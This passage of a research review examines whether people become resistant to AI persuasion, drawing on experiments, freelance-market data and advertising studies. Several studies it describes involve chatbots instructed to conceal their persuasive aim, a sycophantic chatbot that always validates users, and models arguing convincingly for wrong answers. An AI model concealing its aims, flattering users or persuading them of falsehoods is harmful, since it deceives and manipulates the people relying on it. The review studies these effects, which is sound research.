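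Disclosing the instructions lowered the shift by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 issues. People given this disclosure were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and reported more counterarguing. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder, but they were not noticeably angrier. This pattern looks more like counterarguing than reactance. The researchers measured these reactions after the final opinion, so they cannot show that counterarguing caused the resistance.

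It is also unclear which part of the disclosure made participants resist. All three groups knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they could have guessed that it was meant to change their minds. They could not easily have guessed that it had been instructed to hide this. People may resist more when they discover a deception than when a persuader's aim is obvious. If so, people who learn only that chatbots sometimes have goals will resist less than this experiment suggests. People in a real campaign could also close the window after reading the card, whereas these participants had to exchange at least two messages.

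A warning about a chatbot's behavior can have much less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always treated their behavior as reasonable. One group saw no banner, and a second saw one saying that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner said that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's banner added that such validation harms relationships.

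The plain AI banner had no measurable effect. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologize or make amends.

The experiment does not rule out a small effect. The stronger warning lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval extending to a reduction of 0.20. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. Even so, the warnings had no effect comparable to the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr observed.

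One likely reason is that the sycophantic chatbot agreed with its users. Someone who learns that a campaign's chatbot will argue for higher fuel taxes knows which claims to doubt and can think of replies. But if a chatbot tells her she was right to skip her sister's wedding, she has no opposing argument to answer and may not think the general warning applies to her. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the warnings left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before, and this feeling may be how the flattery influences them. A persuasion benchmark that measures whether a model can move people away from their views would not capture this effect, and resistance to one kind of influence may not carry over to the other.

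### Why AI disclosure hurts advertisements more

Marketing research often finds that people react badly to AI content. Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, ran three studies of charity advertisements. People viewed the advertisements less favorably when told that AI had generated the content, and lower credibility helped explain this. Credibility was also central to how the disclosure affected people's intention to donate. The negative effect was smaller among people who thought of AI as more like a human than a machine.

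The results differ from those of the policy experiments partly because the researchers measured different things. An attitude to an advertisement is a judgment of the message, and a label can lower that judgment without changing how much the message persuades people. A voter who learns that AI wrote an argument for importing cheaper medicines might call it soulless and still remember the prices in it. The warnings in the sycophancy experiment also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot much more clearly than they reduced its influence.

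An intention to donate is closer to behavior. Baek and colleagues also describe work by Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023) in which knowing that a charity appeal was AI-generated lowered this intention. People felt less empathy and less guilt at the thought of not giving. But people can say they would donate without giving any money, so a label might change what they say more than what they give.

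The rest of the difference probably comes from the kind of message. An argument from evidence can be just as good whoever wrote it, but an apology or a plea for help depends partly on readers believing that a person meant it, and they lose that belief when they learn that a machine wrote it. Other studies that Baek and colleagues review fit this account. In one, people thought less of emotional advertisements when AI had created them, but responded well to advertisements that appealed to reason regardless of who created them. In another, a rational appeal to visit a tourist destination was more persuasive when people believed that AI had made it. Disclosing AI authorship also did not hurt brand texts that served a practical purpose.

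So AI authorship probably matters least for policy arguments, which many persuasion tests use. A test based on charity appeals or personal testimonials could be more vulnerable.

### Which kind of recognition could drive decay

The formula from the first section, in which a message's measured effect is *c*(1 − *rd*), allows a rough comparison between recognizing AI and recognizing its purpose. In the policy-message experiment, 31% of the people who saw no label thought that AI had written the message. Among those who saw the AI label, 94.6% did. The label therefore raised the recognition rate *r* by about 0.64, and the effect it removed should be

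0.64 × *c* × *d*.

The upper end of the 95% interval is a loss of 1.73 points, which makes *cd* at most 2.7. The unlabeled messages moved people by a little under 10 points, so at that limit *c* would be about 10.5 and the discount *d* about 0.26. The messages therefore lost at most about a quarter of their effect on people who realized that AI had written them, and the best estimate is that they lost none of it. This assumes that readers who were unsure about the author didn't discount the messages at all. If half of them did, the upper limit would rise to about 0.3.

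Disclosing the chatbot's aim halved the shift, which implies a discount of at least 0.5. The discount would be exactly 0.5 if nobody suspected the aim without the disclosure and everybody understood it with the disclosure. If half of the participants already suspected it, the discount would be about 0.67, because the same drop would have to come from fewer people. These figures come from a different experiment, which used a chatbot instead of a written message, so the contrast is only approximate. But it is large, and it suggests that growing awareness of chatbots' aims could lower persuasion scores considerably. By the same arithmetic, scores would fall little or not at all if people only got better at spotting AI policy arguments.

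In conversations with chatbots, recognition of AI can hardly increase further. Suppose that 98% of participants already know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing this halves the effect on them, which is a larger reduction than any of these experiments supports. If the remaining 2% also found out, a score of 12.6 would drop by only about a quarter of a point.

The discount could still rise among people who already recognize AI. If a scandal made people distrust chatbots in general, the same 98% would know they were talking to one, but they would discount its arguments more. A tester who tracked only the recognition rate would miss the cause of the falling score.

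Recognition of AI text can increase more where people still assume a person wrote what they are reading, as with emails, product reviews and charity appeals. Many of these messages also depend on the writer's sincerity or experience, so discovering that AI wrote them could noticeably weaken their influence. Scores on a benchmark that uses unlabeled appeals for money could fall as readers become more likely to suspect that AI wrote them. On a benchmark that uses political conversations with a chatbot, scores are more likely to fall because people become suspicious of what the chatbot has been instructed to do.

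## Does resistance grow with experience of AI?

People can become harder for an AI to persuade within a single sitting. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. In one group, 354 quiz takers chatted about each question with another participant, who earned money whenever the quiz taker chose a particular answer. Another 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 took the quiz alone.

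Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose at random whether the partner should argue for the right or wrong one. They told quiz takers only that the partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

Over the whole quiz, people chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude began about 13 points ahead, but its rate fell by about one point per question while the humans' rate held steady, which would leave it about four points ahead by the last question. In a follow-up study, the model DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the same human persuaders and lost 0.8 points per question, which would have erased its lead by the end.

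The length of a test can affect its score. With the same model and the same kind of audience, a one-question version of this quiz would have put Claude 13 points ahead of people, while the ten-question version put it 7.6 points ahead.

Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. It lost 1.58 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer and 0.45 when it argued for the right one, and the smaller decline could be chance. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, accuracy was 12.2 points higher when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one. Since these effects were similar in size, the two declines should have been similar too if quiz takers had simply stopped listening to Claude. Instead, quiz takers seem to have become better at telling when to ignore it.

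The researchers also looked at what happened after someone saw through a false argument, which they defined as staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while the partner argued for the wrong one. Compliance afterward dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek. With human partners it hardly changed, going from 60.0% to 59.1%.

The drop for Claude is larger than it looks. Someone who ignored her partner would still choose the partner's answer about half the time, because the researchers assigned right and wrong answers with equal odds. Claude's influence above that 50% baseline fell from 22.6 percentage points to 10.5, or by slightly more than half. A campaign's chatbot lost about the same share of its influence when people learned its intent and instructions.

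The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers could not randomize who caught Claude arguing for something false. The people who did may have known more or been more skeptical from the start. But such people should have resisted human partners too, and no similar drop appeared there.

Quiz takers may also have grown tired of the models' style. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repeated turns of phrase and rhetorical devices in each conversation. The average was 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for people. A device that seems natural at first can look like a tactic after several repetitions, which is the change of meaning Friestad and Wright described.

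It is unclear how far these lessons would carry over to other chatbots. The quiz takers learned about one partner, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and few commercial assistants are that unreliable. Because nobody told them what the partner was, some may have decided that this partner was untrustworthy without changing their view of AI. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones might argue more convincingly for wrong answers. People would then notice them less often and have fewer chances to learn.

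### What people learn from a helpful AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long study that is closer to most people's experience of AI. In three sessions two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated by AI. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

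People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help than before the conversation. But their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at spotting fabricated items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed. Judging by keywords in the transcripts, their rate of agreement with the chatbot also rose from 23.0% to 28.5%.

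The study had no comparison group that judged the same items for a month without the chatbot, so boredom or harder items in the later sessions could explain some of the decline. Of the original 105 participants, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. The result still counts against the idea that people get better at recognizing AI fabrications just by seeing more of them, since these participants saw new ones in every session and discussed many of them at length.

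The two studies differ in how reliable the AI was. Rani and colleagues tested their chatbot beforehand and removed the six items it got wrong, so their participants had good reason to rely on it, while the quiz takers had good reason not to rely on Claude. In both studies, people seem to have adjusted their reliance to how accurate the AI was. If so, everyday use may do little to protect people from manipulation, because an assistant that is right about recipes and tax forms for a year gives its users little reason to doubt it when it starts to promote a product.

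How a chatbot helps may also matter. When it asked guiding questions, such as how someone might check a source, people tended to do worse on fabricated items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and better on new ones afterwards (0.29). These correlations are modest and come from about 48 cases, so they are only a hint that people learn less when the chatbot gives them the answer.

In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) gave 242 people in the Netherlands a virtual assistant that they could ask for a recipe each weekday for 15 weekdays. On the fifth, tenth and fifteenth days, it also recommended a little-known brand of lemonade to go with the meal.

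| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Attitude to the lemonade brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Likelihood of considering it | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |

People did not trust the assistant less after three advertisements in three weeks, and they came to like the lemonade brand slightly more. People who trusted the assistant more than they usually did on day 10 also tended to like the brand more on day 15. However, no group saw the brand without the assistant, and people often come to like a name they have seen before, so the assistant may not have caused the increase in liking.

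The number of conversations did not predict trust, but the study had little chance of finding a link because use varied so little. Nearly everyone used the assistant almost every day, partly because the researchers paid a bonus for doing so. The assistant also followed a script and advertised gently. A language model that argued hard for the advertised lemonade every evening might have provoked more resistance.

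*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer series of real arguments. In spring 2025, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with one of four language models about a single topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about math). After each one, they rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

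Most people gave similar ratings from week to week. Those who began with a strong conviction usually kept it, and the amount of opinion change people reported also tended to stay in the same range. So the four conversations didn't make people noticeably easier or harder to persuade. The ratings measure persuasion only roughly, because people can say that a conversation influenced them without changing their position. The website also suggested skeptical replies during the first three exchanges, such as asking whether the model was sure. This may have made people wary from the first week and left less room for resistance to grow.

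### Do frequent users resist more?

If using AI taught people to resist it, frequent users should be harder to persuade. In their tutorial experiment, Fan and colleagues asked participants about their experience with AI before the tutorial. Each additional step on the experience scale multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 0.98, where 1 would mean no relationship. The 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 1.25, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Self-rated expertise in AI had no detectable relationship with persuasion either.

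The 15-minute tutorial, by contrast, cut those odds by 42%, perhaps partly because it showed people things that users seldom see. Participants predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated model answers and chose the response that a training system would reward. They also studied examples of manipulative text, wrote persuasive messages about losing weight, and saw how a model uses emotion and personal details to persuade. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to fix spreadsheets learns a lot about its abilities but very little about how it is trained or how it can persuade people.

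However, the tutorial's effect evidently came from a change that neither the AI literacy test nor the trust scale measured. The tutorial raised people's scores on the literacy test, in which they rated their own understanding, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI dropped by about the same amount among people who watched the video on AI history, so falling trust does not explain the effect either.

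The tutorial's effect was also less selective than what the quiz takers learned. People who had done the tutorial gave in less often to a scam, an appeal for Save the Children and a hotel recommendation, although they rated the hotel assistant as more truthful than the other group did. All the payments were imaginary and the persuasion came straight after the lesson, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still resist a month later with their own money at stake.

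Frequent users seem to trust AI more. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain whether an invented city should approve the budget that experts recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. Participants first decided based on the experts' assessment, then decided again after talking to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

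Between 54 and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. People who used chatbots more often had more trust in the assistant's competence and felt more comfortable relying on it. But frequency of use had no significant direct link with changes in their decision or in their confidence in the experts.

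People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less, yet they were more likely to follow its arguments. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge its advice. Self-reported knowledge of AI is a poor guide to resistance, since it did not predict resistance in the tutorial experiment and predicted less of it in this study.

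Comparisons between frequent and occasional users are more basically flawed because people choose how much to use AI. Suppose a lawyer finds that a chatbot has invented a court case, and she stops using it. Her experience has made her more resistant, but a survey will count her as an occasional user who distrusts AI. The people who still use chatbots every day are mostly those who have had good experiences. A survey could therefore show that frequent users trust AI more even if bad experiences were making many people resistant. To find out what experience does, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or assign them to use AI more or less.

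The link between trust and persuasion is also inconsistent. Among the Italian participants, trust in language models was the strongest predictor of self-reported opinion change. In the flood-barrier study, people who trusted the assistant's competence lost more confidence in the experts, but people who felt more comfortable relying on it lost less. Since Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the conversation, people may have trusted the assistant more because it had convinced them. A fall in public trust in AI would not by itself show that persuasion scores had fallen.

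### When a whole market learns

In one online job market, employers began to discount application letters soon after AI made them easy to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers send a short letter with the price they would charge. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, split at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

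The researchers wanted to know how much employers valued letters tailored to their job. They had a language model score letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. A letter copied almost word for word from one of the worker's earlier applications got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. By spring 2024, the same advantage was worth about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the value of each point fell proportionally further, from about $9 to about $3.

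A tailored letter is valuable to an employer mainly because of what it reveals about the sender. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal is informative if it takes effort or money to send, and if sending it is easier or more worthwhile for the people the employer wants. A programmer who understands a job can write a specific letter quickly and has a good chance of getting hired. One who doesn't would have to work harder for a smaller chance, so he sends the same letter to everyone.

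Suppose half of all applicants are good, and 60% of the good ones and 20% of the others send a tailored letter (these numbers are invented). An employer who receives a tailored letter can be 75% sure it comes from a good applicant. Now suppose that once AI can write the letters, 90% of good applicants and 80% of the others send one. The employer can then be only 53% sure, even if every letter is better than before.

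Galdin and Silbert found this pattern in their data. Before ChatGPT, workers wrote more tailored letters when they spent more time on them, and hired workers who had sent such letters were more likely to do the job well. By 2024, tailored letters no longer predicted good work. Among letters written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

The researchers also simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from letters. Employers there hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market had not reached that point in 2024, since employers still paid more for workers who sent tailored letters.

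Increased competition might explain part of the change. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so employers may have read letters less carefully. The dollar figures above cover only applications that the employer probably looked at, but this only partly solves the problem.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the platform's AI tool on April 19, 2023. Using 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing from the months around that date, they measured tailoring by how closely the words of a cover letter matched those of the job post. After the tool was introduced, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer became 52% weaker, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Both changes began within a month and lasted until the data ended that September.

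Employers could not see who had used the tool. The link with replies fell by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for letters written without it, so employers may have recognized some of the tool's letters. Some of the workers who did not use the tool probably used ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe. Others presumably wrote their own letters and still lost some of the benefit, because employers who cannot tell the two kinds apart have to discount both.

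This resistance develops differently from the kind in most persuasion experiments. Employers only had to notice or hear that good letters had become common. They did not have to identify any particular letter as AI text or suspect its sender of manipulation. They learned to distrust tailoring itself, which anyone can recognize, so the discount *d* in the formula *c*(1 − *rd*) could rise quickly without people getting any better at spotting AI.

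After the tool appeared, the link between tailoring and replies was about equally strong among employers who had already hired on the platform and among newcomers. It had fallen by 51% among the experienced employers, compared with 28.5% among newcomers, but the experienced employers had given tailored letters more weight to begin with. Their larger fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experience made them more resistant. Experience may have taught them that a tailored letter was a good sign, so they had more to unlearn when it stopped being one.

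The data cannot show how employers learned to stop relying on good cover letters. Cui and colleagues point out that most employers on the platform hire for a single project, so few of them could have hired someone because of a good letter, regretted it and changed their approach. Many may have reacted instead to news about ChatGPT or to getting a lot of suspiciously polished applications.

Employers could also rely on a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past reviews. As tailoring lost importance, the link between this score and replies became 22% stronger. The shares of jobs that led to a hire and to finished work did not noticeably change. People who read a political message from a stranger usually have no such score, so they may find it harder to stop relying on the quality of the writing.

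Other messages that matter partly because they show effort could lose their influence in the same way. A personal letter to a politician, for example, shows that a voter cared enough to write it. Benchmarks built on such messages could decay because readers realize how little effort the messages now take, even if nobody learns anything about AI's motives.

Policy arguments may also depend on a signal that is easy to produce, a confident tone. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", than the human persuaders did, and that people complied more when a persuader used them. Confidence is a useful clue among people because they risk embarrassment if they are sure of something and turn out to be wrong. A model can be just as emphatic about a wrong answer without that risk. If people notice this, they have the same reason to discount a confident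 tone that employers had to discount a tailored letter, and confident human persuaders may lose some influence too.

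## What happened to advertising as audiences got used to it?

Advertisers have watched the public get used to their methods for far longer than anyone has studied AI persuasion. There is good evidence that people tire of single advertisements and learn to ignore some formats, such as the web banner, but much weaker evidence that they have become harder to persuade through advertising in general.

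### Tiring of one advertisement

Repetition usually helps an advertisement at first and hurts it later. Marketers call the first stage wear-in and the point where the decline begins wear-out. The standard explanation is two-factor theory, which goes back to work by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne in 1970. People are a little wary of anything new, and repetition makes it familiar, so they come to like it more. But repetition also bores them. Most of the gain from familiarity comes in the first few exposures, while the boredom keeps building.

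Suppose, with invented numbers, that four showings of an advertisement add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 points to how much someone likes it, while boredom subtracts 1 point each time. The total gain is 3 points after the first showing, 4 after the second and third, and 3.5 after the fourth.

Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, found the same rise and fall in agreement when participants heard a message one, three or five times in a row, whichever position the message took. In the second experiment, participants also listed their thoughts. With repetition, counterarguments became rarer and then more common, while thoughts about unrelated things kept increasing. The number of arguments people remembered was unrelated to how much they agreed. Repetition apparently gave people time to see the argument's strengths and then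 to find fault with it.

In *Advertising Repetition*, Schmidt and Eisend (2015) pooled experiments on repeated advertisements and found that attitudes were most favorable at about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. A company that tracked only recall might therefore keep showing an advertisement long after people had begun to dislike it.

Cacioppo and Petty's listeners may have tired sooner because they heard one message over and over without a break. Zuidgeest notes in *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, a summary for marketers, that repetition improves attitudes more when the exposures are spaced out and when people do not care much about the product. Attitudes probably also take more exposures to peak in ordinary life than in a laboratory, where people have little else to look at.

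Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, studied repetition in conditions closer to ordinary life, varying how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the message and produced more reactance, but they did not make people more tired of the messages or change their attitudes. Nearly all of these reactions stayed much the same over the two weeks, but anger rose with each further exposure. Because the advertisements did not change attitudes, the experiment could not test whether persuasive effects wear out. It does suggest that people can become steadily angrier at a campaign without reporting that they are tired of it.

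### Learning to ignore a format

The best-known story of decline in advertising is about the web banner. On October 27, 1994, the online magazine HotWired launched with a banner from the telephone company AT&T that read, "Have you ever clicked your mouse right here? You will." According to Bdaily's *Banner 2.0* (2023), 44% of the people who saw it clicked, and banner click rates have fallen by about 99% since then. That would leave roughly four clicks per thousand views.

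The starting figure is a poor baseline. The trade publication Digiday also gives 44%, based on the recollection of someone who worked on the campaign, but MediaPost's *Happy 20th Birthday, Banner Ads. Now, Please, Retire* (2014) gives 78%. There was no software for counting views, so the agency went through the websites' log files with a highlighter pen. Few people saw the banner, and those who did were exploring the web for its own sake. Most importantly, nobody had seen a banner before, so people clicked partly to find out what would happen, which they could only do once. The later fall therefore reflects the loss of novelty and a change in who was online, as well as whatever people learned about banners.

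Experiments give better evidence of learning. *Just How "Blind" Are We to Advertising Banners on the Web?* (Bayles, 2000) describes a 1998 study by Jan Benway, who asked people to find particular information on a web page. They failed to find it when it was inside a banner, even a large and colorful one. Benway called this "banner blindness". People ignored banners at the top of the page more often than banners lower down, close to the links they needed. They had evidently learned where advertisements appear and stopped looking there, so they missed useful information as well as advertisements.

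In the formula from the first section, *c*(1 − *rd*), someone who skips a banner ad without reading it has a discount *d* of 1. She recognizes the format by its position and looks elsewhere, without needing to suspect the message or argue against it. Most persuasion benchmarks cannot detect this kind of resistance, because they pay participants to read the message or finish the conversation. If half the public learned to close a campaign's chatbot on sight, the chatbot's score among paid participants could stay the same.

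Even so, an advertisement that hardly anyone clicks may still make a brand familiar, so a fall in clicks is not necessarily a fall in persuasion. Bayles also cites a 1999 study by the research firm Ipsos-ASI in which 40% of people could immediately recall a static banner, compared with 41% for a 30-second television commercial.

Resentment of an advertisement can also spread to the place where people saw it. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments involving 10 million people on Yahoo's front page and found that people avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive advertisements there. A website with a pushy chatbot could lose visitors in the same way, including those the chatbot would have persuaded.

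### How quickly people learn, and where they stop

Google has measured this learning much more precisely, because it can choose at random which advertisements people see. People click differently as soon as a page changes, before they have learned anything. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the learning from this immediate reaction. In the first, one group sees changed advertisements for months while another sees the usual ones, and then both groups see identical pages. Any difference in how often they click then must come from what they experienced before. In the second, researchers compare people who see the changed advertisements every day with people who see them for only one day, which lets the researchers follow the learning as it happens.

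Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements on Google's search page. In each case, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves fitted a simple formula reasonably well:

learned change after time *t* = *L*(1 − e^(−*kt*)).

Here *L* is the change people eventually reach and *k* is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes. If people made half of the eventual change in one month (an invented figure), they would make three quarters of it in two months and seven eighths in three. Most of Google's studies exposed people to the changed advertisements for about three months.

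People could also become more willing to click on ads, which Google calls "ads sightedness". Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that whether people became more or less willing to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, judged by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Google acted on this by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half. Similarly, in the AI studies, people who used an accurate chatbot came to rely on it, while people who met a deceptive one became more careful.

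*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment. For three months, groups of about a million members saw more or fewer advertisements than usual. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers compared these groups with members who saw the same density of advertisements only occasionally. Members who saw more advertisements clicked on a smaller share of them. Nearly all of this drop was immediate, and learning accounted for only a small part of it.

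The speed of learning on LinkedIn depended on how often people visited. Among members who had not visited for a month before the experiment, click rates changed gradually and eventually caught up with those of daily users, which differed from normal by a steady amount throughout. Yan and colleagues conclude that daily users learn fast, but daily users had already seen thousands of advertisements and may have had little left to learn. Most of the long-term effects were still growing when the three months ended, so effects can take longer to level off than they seem to have taken at Google.

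### Has advertising as a whole lost its power?

Economists measure the power of advertising by its elasticity, the percentage change in a brand's sales when its advertising changes by 1%. Suppose a company sells a million packets of tea a year and increases its advertising by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.2, its sales rise by 2%, or 20,000 packets. Short-term elasticity covers sales in the same period as the advertising, and long-term elasticity also includes later sales.

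Two well-known reviews seem to show a large decline. *How Advertising Affects Sales* (Assmus, Farley and Lehmann, 1984) found an average short-term elasticity of 0.22. *How Well Does Advertising Work?* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) found an average of 0.12 and reported that elasticities had fallen over time. A more recent review, *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025), puts the average close to zero. The table shows what each estimate would mean for the tea company.

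| Review | Short-term elasticity | Extra packets | Long-term elasticity | Extra packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assmus and colleagues, 1984 | 0.22 | 22,000 | 0.41 | 41,000 |
| Sethuraman and colleagues, 2011 | 0.12 | 12,000 | 0.24 | 24,000 |
| Korkames and colleagues, 2025 | 0.0008 | 80 | 0.03 | 3,000 |

Korkames and colleagues show that their low figure in this table comes from their statistical methods, not from the public becoming almost immune to advertising over forty years. When they took a simple average of their 496 short-term estimates, as earlier reviewers had done, they got 0.09. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates reduced this to 0.004, and correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.0008. All three figures come from the same studies of the same audiences, so growing resistance cannot explain the differences between them.

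Publication bias has such a large effect because small studies produce imprecise estimates, which can be statistically significant only if they happen to be large. If researchers tend to report significant results and omit the rest, the average will be too high. Korkames and colleagues found this pattern, with larger elasticities in the less precise studies, and used it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. MSI's *How Well Do TV Ads Really Work?* describes a separate brand-by-brand analysis of television advertising, which also found smaller effects than those in the published literature.

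Researchers disagree about whether elasticities fell at all. A working-paper version of Sethuraman and colleagues' review, *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011), covered 872 estimates from studies published between 1960 and 2008 and described the average as "relatively stable". Korkames and colleagues found that the estimates in the original studies had, if anything, risen by 0.00004 a year. (They give the total rise over fifty years as 0.02, but their yearly figure adds up to 0.002.) They also found the highest elasticities for internet advertising, even though the web banner is the standard example of a format that people learned to ignore. One format can apparently lose its effect while others in the same medium work well.

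Any real decline could also have causes other than resistance, such as more competition or older products. *Brand Marketing*, a chapter of an online book, summarizes a 2008 study by Danaher, Bonfrer and Dhar, who found that a brand's elasticity falls when its rivals advertise in the same week. Sethuraman and colleagues found that advertising works better for products early in their life than for established ones. Elasticities could therefore fall as markets fill up with rival and established brands, even if people were no more resistant to advertising than in 1960.

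Audiences could also have grown more resistant while advertising elasticities stayed steady, because advertisers have had decades to improve their methods and better advertisements could have made up the difference. To separate the two effects, researchers would have needed to show the same 1960s commercials to a fresh sample of viewers every ten years, and nobody has done this.

Neither corrected average can be distinguished from zero, but Korkames and colleagues warn against concluding that advertising does nothing. Their data mostly cover modest changes in spending by companies that may already advertise about as much as is worthwhile. The tea company might gain little from 10% more advertising and still lose many customers if it stopped altogether. *The Effectiveness of Advertising* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2016) combined 44 meta-analyses of various outcomes and found an average effect size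 of 0.2, although publication bias may have inflated this figure too.

### Would people tire of chatbots in the same way?

A chatbot can write a new message every time, so people have less chance to tire of any one message than of a jingle. Advertisers have tried something similar by varying their advertisements. Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990), in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation*, showed students a slide presentation that included either four or eight advertisements for an invented pen. Some students saw the same advertisement each time. Others saw versions with different endorsers, layouts and wording, but the same arguments.

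Students who had no particular reason to care about pens responded better to varied advertisements than to identical ones, but the advantage shrank with repetition. After four advertisements, they rated the pen 2.10 on a scale from −4 to 4 if the advertisements varied and 0.93 if they were identical. After eight, the ratings were 1.38 and 1.03, and the difference was not statistically significant. Schumann and colleagues suggest that students may have tired of the theme that all the versions shared, in which members of different professions endorsed the pen.

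In a second experiment, the varied advertisements looked alike but gave different reasons to buy the pen. Students who expected to choose a pen as a gift rated the campaign 1.15 after three varied advertisements and −1.05 after three identical ones. After five advertisements, the ratings were −0.30 for the varied campaign and −0.15 for the identical one. Each group had only 20 students, and everyone saw all the advertisements in one sitting, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But both experiments suggest that variety delays wear-out without preventing it.

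People may take even longer to tire of chatbots than of these advertisements, because a chatbot can change its wording and arguments together and respond to what the user has just said. It may also talk about taxes one day and vaccines the next, so that only its style and manner stay the same, but people may still tire of those. In the quiz study in the previous section, Claude's influence fell by about a point per question even though it wrote a new argument for each one.

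Whether people will learn to skip AI persuasion as they skip banners depends on how easily they can spot it. People may soon close a campaign's chatbot without reading it, because it always pops up in the same corner of the website and looks familiar. AI-written emails and forum posts are harder to spot because they have no fixed position or look, and developers can change the style of their models. People who ask an assistant a question want the answer, as they do when they use a search engine, so whether they read it will probably depend more on how useful past answers were than on the format.

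Repetition could also help the persuader. In *The impact of repetition-induced familiarity on agreement with weak and strong arguments*, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) presented arguments once or twice. When people gave the content little thought, repetition made even weak arguments more persuasive. If many AI-written posts make the same claim in different words, readers may not see any one post often enough to tire of it, but the claim may become familiar and start to seem true. A benchmark that tests each participant once would miss this effect.

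Wear-in might raise persuasion scores for a time. In the Dutch recipe study, people liked the lemonade brand slightly more after the assistant had recommended it three times. Attitudes to advertisements peak much later, at about ten exposures. People who find it strange to discuss politics with a chatbot may likewise become more open to its arguments once they are used to doing so.

Advertising suggests that audiences get used to some things much faster than others. People can tire of a message within minutes if they hear it repeatedly. They take weeks or months to adjust to a change in the advertisements on a website they use, and longer if they seldom visit it. There is no reliable sign that people have become harder to persuade through advertising in general over decades. If AI persuasion follows the same course, scores for a recognizable style or format could fall within months, while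 AI systems that use other styles and formats keep most of their influence.

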